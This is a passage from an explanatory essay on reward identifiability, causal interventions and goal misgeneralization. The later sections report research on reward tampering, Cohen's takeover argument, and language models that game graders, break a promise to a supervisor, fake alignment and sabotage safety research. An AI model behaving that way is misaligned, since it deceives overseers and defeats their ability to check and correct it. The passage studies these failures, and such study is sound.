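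The bounds assume no hidden common causes, no feedback and no bias in which cases enter the data. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that, with hidden common causes, N experiments on single variables or 2 log₂ N on several at once would be enough. But Eberhardt's later paper, *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, shows that experiments on one variable at a time cannot identify the causal structure without further assumptions about the form of the causal relationships. Without those assumptions, identifying the structure takes a large set of experiments that each intervene on many variables. Pepinsky (2014) discusses this result in *Single-intervention Experiments and Causal Discovery*.

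### Interventions that miss their target

Eberhardt and colleagues' bounds apply to interventions that take full control of a variable. *Interventions and Causal Inference*, by Eberhardt and Scheines, compares these with "soft" interventions, which change a variable while its usual causes still affect it. Giving people an extra $10,000 a year is a soft intervention on income, because their education and family background still influence their income.

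If experimenters can apply soft interventions, which influence variables without fully controlling them, to many variables at once, a single experiment is enough to find the whole causal graph. Interventions that take full control require log₂ N + 1 experiments for N variables. But with soft interventions the analysis requires more data, and hidden common causes can make some graphs impossible to distinguish.

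A soft intervention in the nine-square room could move the coin one square below where the generator would have put it. The coin would then always be in the middle of the right-hand column, so the agent could rule out the corner as the source of the reward, but not that middle square. Because the generator would still determine the coin's position, the shift would only replace one perfect correlation with another. If the designers chose the size and direction of the shift at random for each level, the correlation would disappear.

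Interventions can also affect variables other than the intended one. Eberhardt and Scheines note that their results do not hold for "fat-hand" interventions, which change two variables in a correlated way. Choo, Shiragur and Uhler (2024), in *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions*, study a version of this problem found in gene editing, where an attempt to switch off one gene can also switch off others. In their model, each attempt affects a random set of variables. The experimenter knows how likely each attempt is to separate any two linked variables, and can see afterwards which variables it affected.

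An intervention helps distinguish two features if it changes exactly one of them. Suppose that each time a designer moves the coin, there is a 90% chance that the end wall moves too. The designer then needs ten edits on average to separate the coin from the wall once. If the wall always moves too, no number of edits will separate them.

Choo and colleagues distinguish between confirming a proposed graph and finding an unknown one. An efficient method can confirm a graph of n variables at an expected cost within a factor of order log n of the lowest possible. But for some graphs, every search method needs on the order of n times as many interventions as confirming the graph would take. They therefore also compare the cost of their search method with the cost of confirming the hardest graph that fits the same observational data, and show that it is within a factor of order (log n)⁴.

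The assumption that experimenters can see what an intervention affected is strong, and Choo and colleagues concede that it often fails. A designer who did not notice the wall moving would think the new levels had separated the coin from the wall.

### Choosing environments for a demonstrator

The tests so far show whether a reward occurred. Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who sees no rewards, only the behavior of a demonstrator who already has a goal. The experimenter can remove experimental unidentifiability, the kind that comes from seeing too few environments, by choosing the environments in which the demonstrator acts.

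The most powerful experimenter that Amin and Singh consider can set the probability that any action leads from any state to any other. They prove that this experimenter can find the reward of each of d states to within ε, using on the order of log(d/ε) environments. Rewards are scaled so that the worst state has 0 and the best has 1.

The method first finds the best and the worst state. The experimenter pairs the states and lets the demonstrator either stay in a state or move to its partner. The choice shows that the demonstrator likes the chosen state at least as much as the other. One environment can contain all the pairs, so each environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst.

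The experimenter then offers a choice in every other state. The demonstrator can stay there for good, or accept a gamble that leads permanently to either the best or the worst state. Suppose a state is worth 0.3. The demonstrator accepts a gamble with a 50% chance of the best state but refuses one with a 25% chance, so the experimenter learns that the value is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each further gamble halves this range, and the experimenter can test all the states at once.

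In the nine-square room, a state consists of the agent's square and the coin's square, so there are 81 states. Finding the best state takes up to seven environments, finding the worst takes up to another seven, and seven rounds of gambles determine the values of the other states to within 0.01. With 21 environments, the experimenter can therefore find out whether the demonstrator wants the coin or the corner.

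No set of environments removes representational unidentifiability, so the method cannot recover the original scale of the rewards. The theorem also excludes constant rewards. It assumes that the experimenter knows all the states and sees what the demonstrator would do in each one, that reward depends only on the state, and that the demonstrator acts optimally in every environment. People are unlikely to act optimally in a series of unfamiliar worlds.

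Amin and Singh also study an experimenter who can choose only from a limited set of environments. Trying all of them gives all the information available, but may not identify the reward function. At each step, their method chooses the environment that is sure to rule out the largest volume of possible reward functions. They prove that it rules out nearly as much as the best possible plan with only a logarithmic factor more environments.

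They tested this method in simulated 10 × 10 mazes where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. They measured the largest error in the estimated reward of any square, averaged over 20 simulations:

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Best result with a single maze | More than 5 |
| Best method with 25 random mazes | 0.97 |
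| 25 mazes chosen one after another | 0.27 |

The chosen mazes needed only 16 rounds to reach the same error as the random ones. Random mazes also seemed to stop providing new information, even though random subsets of features worked nearly as well as planned ones. One likely explanation is that random walls rarely force a choice between the squares the experimenter still needs to compare.

A learner still needs different environments even when a person helps it. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* discusses a method in which a human and an agent act together so the human can actively resolve the agent's uncertainty about the reward. The reward function is still not identifiable, because both stay in a single environment.

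### What competence across many shifts reveals

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that copes with many changes to its environment must have learned a good deal about what causes what. The proof covers an agent that makes a single decision and receives a *utility*, a score that depends on its choice and on the state of the world. An experimenter changes the environment by fixing or altering variables, for example by moving an object, and tells the agent about the change. The experimenter may also apply different changes with chosen probabilities, or hide some of what the agent normally sees.

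The theorem applies to agents whose regret is at most δ under every such change. In almost all environments, such an agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. The model's error is proportional to δ when δ is small, and zero for a perfect agent.

Richens and Everitt's proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates it with an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden property of the patient determines which one works. Suppose treatment A cures a fraction a of the patients with this property, treatment B cures a fraction b of those without it, and neither helps anyone else. If an experimenter gives patients the property with probability α, A cures a fraction αa of all patients and B cures (1 − α)b. An optimal agent switches from B to A when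 these fractions are equal. If it switches at α = 0.4, then 0.4a = 0.6b, so a is 1.5 times b. The proof repeats this kind of calculation until it has recovered the whole model.

The calculation works only because the observer knows that the agent values every cure equally. If instead a = b, but the agent valued a cure by treatment A 1.5 times as much as a cure by B, it would still switch at 0.4. Levine notes more generally that, without further assumptions, an observer cannot infer both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behavior alone.

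A causal model also does not determine an agent's goal. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate model lets an agent find the best policy for any utility that depends on the model's variables. An agent in the nine-square room could therefore know exactly how the generator places the coin and what happens when the agent touches it, and use this knowledge to reach the corner.

An agent with low regret for "coin" under every change, including changes to the coin's position, pursues the coin when it moves. But the theorem assumes this competence and does not cover how training could produce it. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify.

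Their proof doesn't cover tasks in which the agent's actions change the states that determine its utility, which excludes most games. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extend the result to such tasks in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that can achieve many different multi-step goals. Such an agent's policy encodes how its environment responds to actions, and the encoding is more accurate for agents that achieve longer goals. Here too, someone tells the agent which goal to pursue.

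### Goals that every training distribution leaves open

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats the goal as unknown. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two utility functions if both have the same optimal policies under every distribution used in training. This extends the concept of a non-distinguishing level to a whole training program. Designers could train an agent in a thousand versions of the nine-square room, varying the lighting and starting square, but the program would still be ambiguous between "coin" and "corner" if the coin were in the corner in every version.

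The paper's lemma that such ambiguity can lead to goal misgeneralization applies to methods that may produce any agent that is optimal in training, so it does not cover methods that reliably select the intended goal from those that fit equally well.

The paper's example is an agent that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. If all the training labels are right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would think" lead to the same answers. To separate these goals, designers would need code with a mistake too subtle for the engineer to notice. But the engineer would label this code correct, so adding it to training would reward the wrong goal. The paper proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal under all changes to the environment imitates the evaluator.

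An outside observer also needs some assumption about the agent's goal to predict its behavior. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical agent that knows how well two treatments work in its current patients. For the 40% of patients with a certain blood pressure, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Another drug then gives all patients that blood pressure. The data do not show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment after this change, so an agent that fits the data perfectly might prefer either one.

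Bellot and colleagues calculate how much better or worse the agent might expect treatment 1 to be than treatment 0, on a scale from −1 to 1. An observer can rule out treatment 0 only if the lowest possible value is above zero:

| What the observer knows about the agent's goal | Lowest possible value for treatment 1 |
|---|---|
| It is the recorded health outcome | −0.4 |
| It is satisfied in at least 90% of cases with a good recorded outcome | −0.64 |
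| Nothing | −1 |

In the last case, the observer's data do not restrict the answer. When the agent's goal is known, observing the agent in several environments narrows the range of possible values. If the agent learns only that some variable will change, but not how, the data again do not restrict the answer.

### Features that nobody has listed

All the test counts assume that the list of candidates is complete. In the binary scheme for eight features, feature 7 appears in every test and feature 0 in none. If the reward actually comes from an unlisted feature, such as the background color, and that color is present in every test, the results will wrongly identify feature 7.

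A fourth test can reveal that the reward depends on something other than the eight listed features. Four tests have 16 possible patterns of answers, so designers can give each listed feature a pattern that is neither "always rewarded" nor "never rewarded". If either of those two patterns occurs, something outside the list must be responsible. This check fails if the unlisted feature always accompanies a listed one.

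Running every possible experiment on the listed variables may not be enough to identify the causal structure. *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* gives an example in which no experiment on three variables, x, y and z, can distinguish two causal structures. An experiment that also intervenes on two further variables shows that x directly causes z.

The learner may also use different features from those its designers have in mind. Levine raises this problem for causal models that researchers extract from an agent's behavior, since someone has to choose the model's variables. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* avoids the problem by assuming that the agent and its designers use the same variables. This assumption did not hold for Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, for which yellow was two features.

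Without a list, a learner can look for *invariance*, a relationship with reward that stays the same across environments. Suppose the learner has a blurry camera, so using the coin to predict reward makes it right 75% of the time in every environment. Using a lamp makes it right 90% of the time in one set of levels and 80% in another set of the same size. If the learner combines all the data, it will rely on the lamp, which gives the right prediction 85% of the time overall. But it can reject the lamp by comparing the two sets and finding that the lamp's accuracy changes, even if no designer thought of lamps.

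*Invariant risk minimization*, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains models on this principle. It requires a label showing which environment each example came from. Richens and Everitt point out that this label plays the same role as the information about changes that their agents receive.

An invariance test can reject a feature only if the feature's relationship to reward varies between environments. If the lamp predicted reward with 90% accuracy in both sets of levels, it would pass. The corner also passes if the coin is there in every environment. More environments help only if at least one of them changes the false relationship. The test can also reject the true cause if, for example, poor lighting makes the coin harder to recognize in one set of levels and so changes its accuracy.

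Randomizing the intended feature is more reliable where designers can do it. Eberhardt and colleagues trace the idea to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who proposed in the 1930s that randomizing a treatment removes the influence of all its other causes, known or unknown. Placing the coin at random separates it from the end wall, the background and everything else whose position doesn't depend on the coin, including features the designers haven't listed. They still have to separately vary features that move with the coin, such as its color and shape.

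Designers sometimes cannot randomize the intended feature. For example, nobody can assign cancer to patients at random, so the designers of Shah and colleagues' skin-lesion classifier would have had to notice the rulers and vary them instead.

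## What happens when the agent can change the environment itself

Suppose the agent in the nine-square room has a hook. When it stands next to the coin, it can step away and drag the coin onto the square it just left. The generator still puts the coin in the top right corner at the start of every episode, and the episode still ends only when the agent steps onto the coin. But the agent can now reach a separating transition, so it can find out through its own actions where the reward comes from.

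The test takes five moves. The agent goes up twice and right once to reach the square left of the coin. It then steps left, dragging the coin out of the corner, and steps right onto the coin. If the reward is 1, the coin is the source, and if it is 0, the corner is. The agent's learning algorithm can be the same as before, because only its actions have to change to separate the coin from the corner.

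Being able to run this test does not give the agent a reason to run it. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the coin has a return of 0.73. The test delays the reward by one move, so the return falls to 0.66 even if the coin is the source of the reward. The result is also useless to the agent as long as every level starts with the coin in the corner.

The agent would have a reason to move the coin if it suspected that the corner gives the reward. Entering an empty corner does not end the episode, so the agent could drag the coin away, walk around it into the corner on the eighth move, and then step out and back in for another reward every second move. If "corner" is right, this has a return of about 2.5 in a long episode. If the corner gives nothing, the agent can step onto the coin next and still get 0.43. An agent that cares only about reward would therefore try this experiment in this room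 if it gave "corner" a probability above about 14%, because doing so would raise its expected return.

### Preschoolers and a glued pair of beads

Young children run such tests without a prize. In *Where science starts*, Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011) showed 60 preschoolers, aged four and a half on average, a machine that lit up and played music when certain beads touched it. The experimenter first placed four beads on the machine one at a time. All four set it off for 20 of the children, but only two did for the other 40. Each child then saw two new pairs of beads, one that could be snapped apart and one that was glued together. Both pairs set off the machine, and the experimenter left the child to play for a minute.

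When a pair works, the first bead, the second bead, or both could be responsible. If half of all beads work, these three possibilities are equally likely. Putting the whole pair on the machine again gives no information, while testing one bead alone gives 0.92 bits on average. If 95% of beads work, the same test gives only 0.28 bits, because both beads probably work. Cook and colleagues define the best experiment as the one that maximizes this *expected information gain*.

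The children's play roughly followed it. Only 1 of the 20 children who had seen every bead work pulled the loose pair apart and tested each bead alone, compared with 19 of the 40 who had seen half the beads work. The groups tried about the same number of different activities, so the children with ambiguous evidence were not just playing more widely.

In a second experiment, 40 other children received only the glued pair. The experimenter had always laid it flat, so that both beads touched the machine. Of the 20 children who had seen half the beads work, nine stood the pair on end so that only one bead touched the machine, and tested each bead in turn. Only one of the 20 who had seen every bead work did this. Nobody had shown the children how, and the researchers had not thought of it until they saw children do it in a pilot study. To know which features an agent can separate, a designer has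 to consider everything the agent's actions can do, including uses that nobody intended.

The children were wrong about how the machine worked. The experimenter controlled it with a hidden switch, and when the switch was on, anything that pressed the platform set the machine off. A child who found that only the second bead worked had correctly observed what the machine did, but the experimenter had caused the difference between the beads. An agent that tests its rewards can make the same mistake, because it can learn from its experiments when the reward arrives but not why somebody set it up that way.

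### Agents that look for causal experiments

*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that seeks out such tests. The paper's introductory example is a door that opens with a push unless someone has locked it. An agent that has met only unlocked doors would conclude that pushing always opens doors. The paper's agent therefore learns a separate causal graph for each hidden condition, such as "locked" and "unlocked", and estimates a probability for every possible arrow in each graph.

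A curiosity reward sums the agent's uncertainty about all these arrows, so it is highest in states where the agent knows least about what affects what. To check an arrow from one variable to another, the agent sets the first to a new value and compares how the second behaves with what it would have expected without the intervention. Under certain assumptions, the agent can identify a graph if, for each arrow, at least one intervention targets exactly one of the arrow's two variables. The hook meets this condition for the coin and the corner.

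Zhao and colleagues added noise to some variables in a simulated environment called Chemical, then tested how well the agent predicted unfamiliar states. In one version, its accuracy was 63%, compared with 58% for an earlier method with a similar design. Without the checks by intervention, accuracy fell to 48%. In a second version, where the causes formed a chain, the checks made little difference, with accuracy at 52% with them and 50% without. Scores also varied a good deal between runs, so the evidence for the checks is encouraging but uneven.

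The method assumes that the agent can change the variables it is uncertain about. In the room without the hook, the curiosity reward might keep leading the agent to investigate a question it could not answer.

### Experiments that can count only against the intended goal

Giving the agent more power to experiment also adds another candidate goal: "make the reward signal high". The *reward signal* is the number that reaches the learning algorithm, which may differ from what the designer wanted that number to measure. Unlike "get the coin" and "get to the corner", this goal is about the signal rather than the room.

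A goal that refers to the reward signal itself predicts every reward correctly in every environment. If the signal agrees with the intended goal wherever the agent goes, the agent's experience fits both goals equally well. If the agent finds a step where they disagree, the reward follows the signal, and the agent learns that the reward was not tracking the intended goal. No step could show the reward following the intended goal instead of the signal, so wider exploration can only leave the balance between the two explanations unchanged or tip it toward the signal.

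Cohen, Hutter and Osborne drew far-reaching conclusions from a similar asymmetry in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. Since the number on the box is always right, designers need not worry about measuring the wrong thing. But the agent's past rewards match both the number on the box and the number the camera sees, so either could explain them.

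In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument's six premises. The first is that a sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. His example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out early in each game what might earn a reward, and then test its ideas.

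The second premise is that the agent plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it will seek information when the expected benefit outweighs what it gives up to get it. The third is that it does not start out regarding "camera" as far less plausible than "box". Cohen accepts that the third premise would be false for a chess program, because "winning brings reward" is a much simpler theory than one that includes a planet, a computer and a chess game simulated on it. But an agent whose work already requires it to understand computers and cameras needs to add very little to its model of the world to consider the second kind of explanation.

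The fourth premise is that the agent loses little reward by testing. The agent could slip a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent gives "camera" a probability of 1%, and placing the paper means giving up one unit of reward. If "camera" is right, a paper with a 1 on it raises every later reward by 0.4. The expected gain is 4 units over 1,000 steps, which makes the test worthwhile, but only 0.02 units over five steps.

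These four premises imply that the agent will run the test. Its reward will match the number on the paper, so it will discard the "box" hypothesis and try to maximize the number that the camera sees.

The other two premises concern how much harm would follow. The fifth is that the agent's actions include a way to gain lasting control over the signal, and that an advanced agent would find it. The sixth is that such an agent would beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that can be won. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short article for general readers in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and humans, so it would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

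### Whether such an agent would want reward

Critics, including Alex Turner in the essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, object that an agent need not want reward just because reward shaped it. One of Cohen's interviewers compares training to breeding dogs. If a breeder repeatedly picks the best dog in a litter, none of the dogs has to know or care about the selection. Many trained agents do seem indifferent to their rewards. For example, Shah and colleagues' agent kept following a misleading partner.

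Cohen replies that such agents are not advanced in the relevant sense. An agent that has to learn what counts as success in each new task must treat some of its observations, such as the score on a screen or a user's praise, as evidence about its goal. The agent can interfere with those observations. Cohen also doubts that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to.

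This reply is convincing about what an advanced agent would know, but less convincing about what it would want. A person may know that a drug would bring intense pleasure and still refuse it because it would change what they care about. Likewise, an agent could discover that its reward depends on the camera and still pursue a high number on the box. But whenever an agent tampers with the signal and nobody corrects the result, training strengthens the behavior that led to the tampering. The dispute therefore depends partly on how many opportunities the agent has during training to tamper without being corrected.

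Evolution seems to be a counterexample, because natural selection favored people who left many descendants, yet few people make that their main aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and that selection acts only on lives people actually lead. Sperm banks, for example, have not existed long enough to change human motives. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could test a policy in imagined situations and correct it before they arise. This difference weakens the analogy, but it does not show that today's training methods correct policies so thoroughly.

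Cohen also considers goal misgeneralization, with the example of a game in which a star always appears on the right. When the star moves to the left, an advanced agent should go to the star or to the right, whichever seems more plausible as the goal, and change its behavior if no reward arrives. He thinks an agent that sticks to one explanation is too closed-minded to be very capable. But an agent can correct itself this way only if it still receives rewards after training.

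Designers can also try to make one of the premises false. An agent that cares only about the next few rewards would gain too little from testing, although Cohen warns that it might try to break the clock that ends its episode. He has proposed confining such an agent in a sealed room with a human operator and having it care only about rewards that arrive before the operator leaves. Tampering might then mislead the operator, but it could not help the agent secure rewards later. He has also proposed an agent that assumes the worst about any course of action it has not tried.

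One of the interviewers suggests training the agent to reject the wrong explanation. During training, the designers could hold a sheet of paper in front of the camera and press a button to mark the resulting rewards as invalid. Cohen points out that the agent could still conclude that reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody presses the button. This explanation is slightly more complicated than the original one, so enough of these examples might make it implausible to the agent. The examples would work by changing the explanation's prior probability, since rewards that really do pass through a camera can never refute an explanation based on what the camera sees.

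### Language models that can pass a check without doing the task

Developers train language models to write code by letting them work on a computer and rewarding solutions that pass automatic checks. The program that scores a solution is called the *grader*. As long as its checks are good, doing the task and satisfying the grader earn the same reward. But a model that can change files may also be able to change what the checks examine, or the checks themselves, which would give it something like the hook.

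*Countdown-Code* (2026) follows models through such training and records their true reward separately from the reward they can get by cheating. In two of the models, cheating began when the true reward stopped rising, and in two others when it fell. This timing is consistent with a model finding an easier source of reward and then having little to gain from getting better at the task. The cheating carried over to other programming problems, though it was less common on a harder set, where cheating successfully was also more difficult.

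A model that cheats may have learned a single trick, or it may have learned to do whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell the difference in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Watching the model in ordinary training does not reveal this, because a reward-seeking model and one pursuing the intended goal behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

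Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, articles and training manuals. The first copy's documents described a grader that preferred one harmless style of code and users who preferred another. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the models had no described behavior to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured how often each one used a given style. If each copy favored the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

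Each copy had to learn about two parties with opposite preferences. In early trials, the documents described only one party, and the models inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please users. Stating the preferences in the prompt was also unreliable, because a model could recognize the test and give the answer it thought the examiners wanted.

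To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party for all three models. On three other sets of tasks, it was right for two of the models, but its results showed the one trained to please users slightly favoring the grader. The unmodified model had already leaned toward the grader.

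Højmark and colleagues then tested two models that the research organization Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks and that had learned to tamper with the checks. The table shows how far the use of one style shifted toward the grader's supposed preference, averaged over three opposing parties:

| Model | Shift before this training | Shift after it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 percentage points | 86 percentage points |
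| Kimi K2.5 | 2 percentage points | 15 percentage points |

The documents did not mention tampering, and the style of the code was unrelated to it. These models found that they could pass a check without doing the task, and apparently learned something broader than that trick. The large difference between them shows that the same kind of opportunity can affect some models more than others.

The researchers also examined o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, at four stages of training, all before any safety training. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The versions differed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the later ones were not simply responding more strongly to all the documents.

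In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward completing the task | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
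|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could get ahead by falsifying reports, gave a similar result. In the promise test, the late version usually behaved honestly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Designers who saw only that behavior could easily have concluded that the model valued honesty.

The o3 results come from a single training run, and the trend was weaker on some tasks than on others. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unmeasured ways. Most of the tasks were short, so the results provide little evidence about long projects. But the comparison between versions is stronger evidence than the absolute numbers, because a bias in the documents would have affected early and late versions alike.

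Højmark and colleagues also review signs of reward-seeking in newer models. In about 5% of Claude Opus 4.8 training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was taking a grader into account. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training, so the representation was influencing what the model did.

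Learning to cheat on programming tasks can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments from Anthropic, where it learned to cheat. In later tests, it also pretended to share its developers' aims in half of its responses and sabotaged AI safety research in 12% of cases, although nobody had trained it to do either. Instructions that changed what cheating meant in the training tasks reduced these wider effects but not the cheating itself. Such instructions bring the stated goal closer to what the grader rewards, so the model can earn the reward without acting against its developers' wishes. Højmark and colleagues note that this remedy is only partial.

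CoinRun's designers can vary where the coin appears, but adding similar variety to training may not remove reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns the full reward in every new situation, so training does not correct the reward-seeking.

### The same mistake with and without the hook

The nine-square room shows why the reward signal matters more as an agent's powers grow. Take again the case in which the programmers want the agent to get the coin but mistakenly reward it for entering the corner. The best possible returns are as follows:

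| | Code rewards the coin | Code rewards the corner by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the hook | 0.73, and the agent cannot identify the source | 0.73, and the agent cannot identify the source |
| Agent with the hook | 0.73, and the agent can find out that it is the coin | About 2.5, and the agent can find out that it is the corner |

The agent can use the hook to drag the coin out of the corner and test which of the two gives the reward. The result depends entirely on the code. If the code correctly rewards the coin, the experiment supports the goal the programmers had in mind. If it rewards the corner by mistake, the agent's best policy is to drag the coin aside and step in and out of the empty corner. The programmers could have checked the reward in every level their generator produces without finding this mistake, because the coin is always in the corner until the agent moves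 it.
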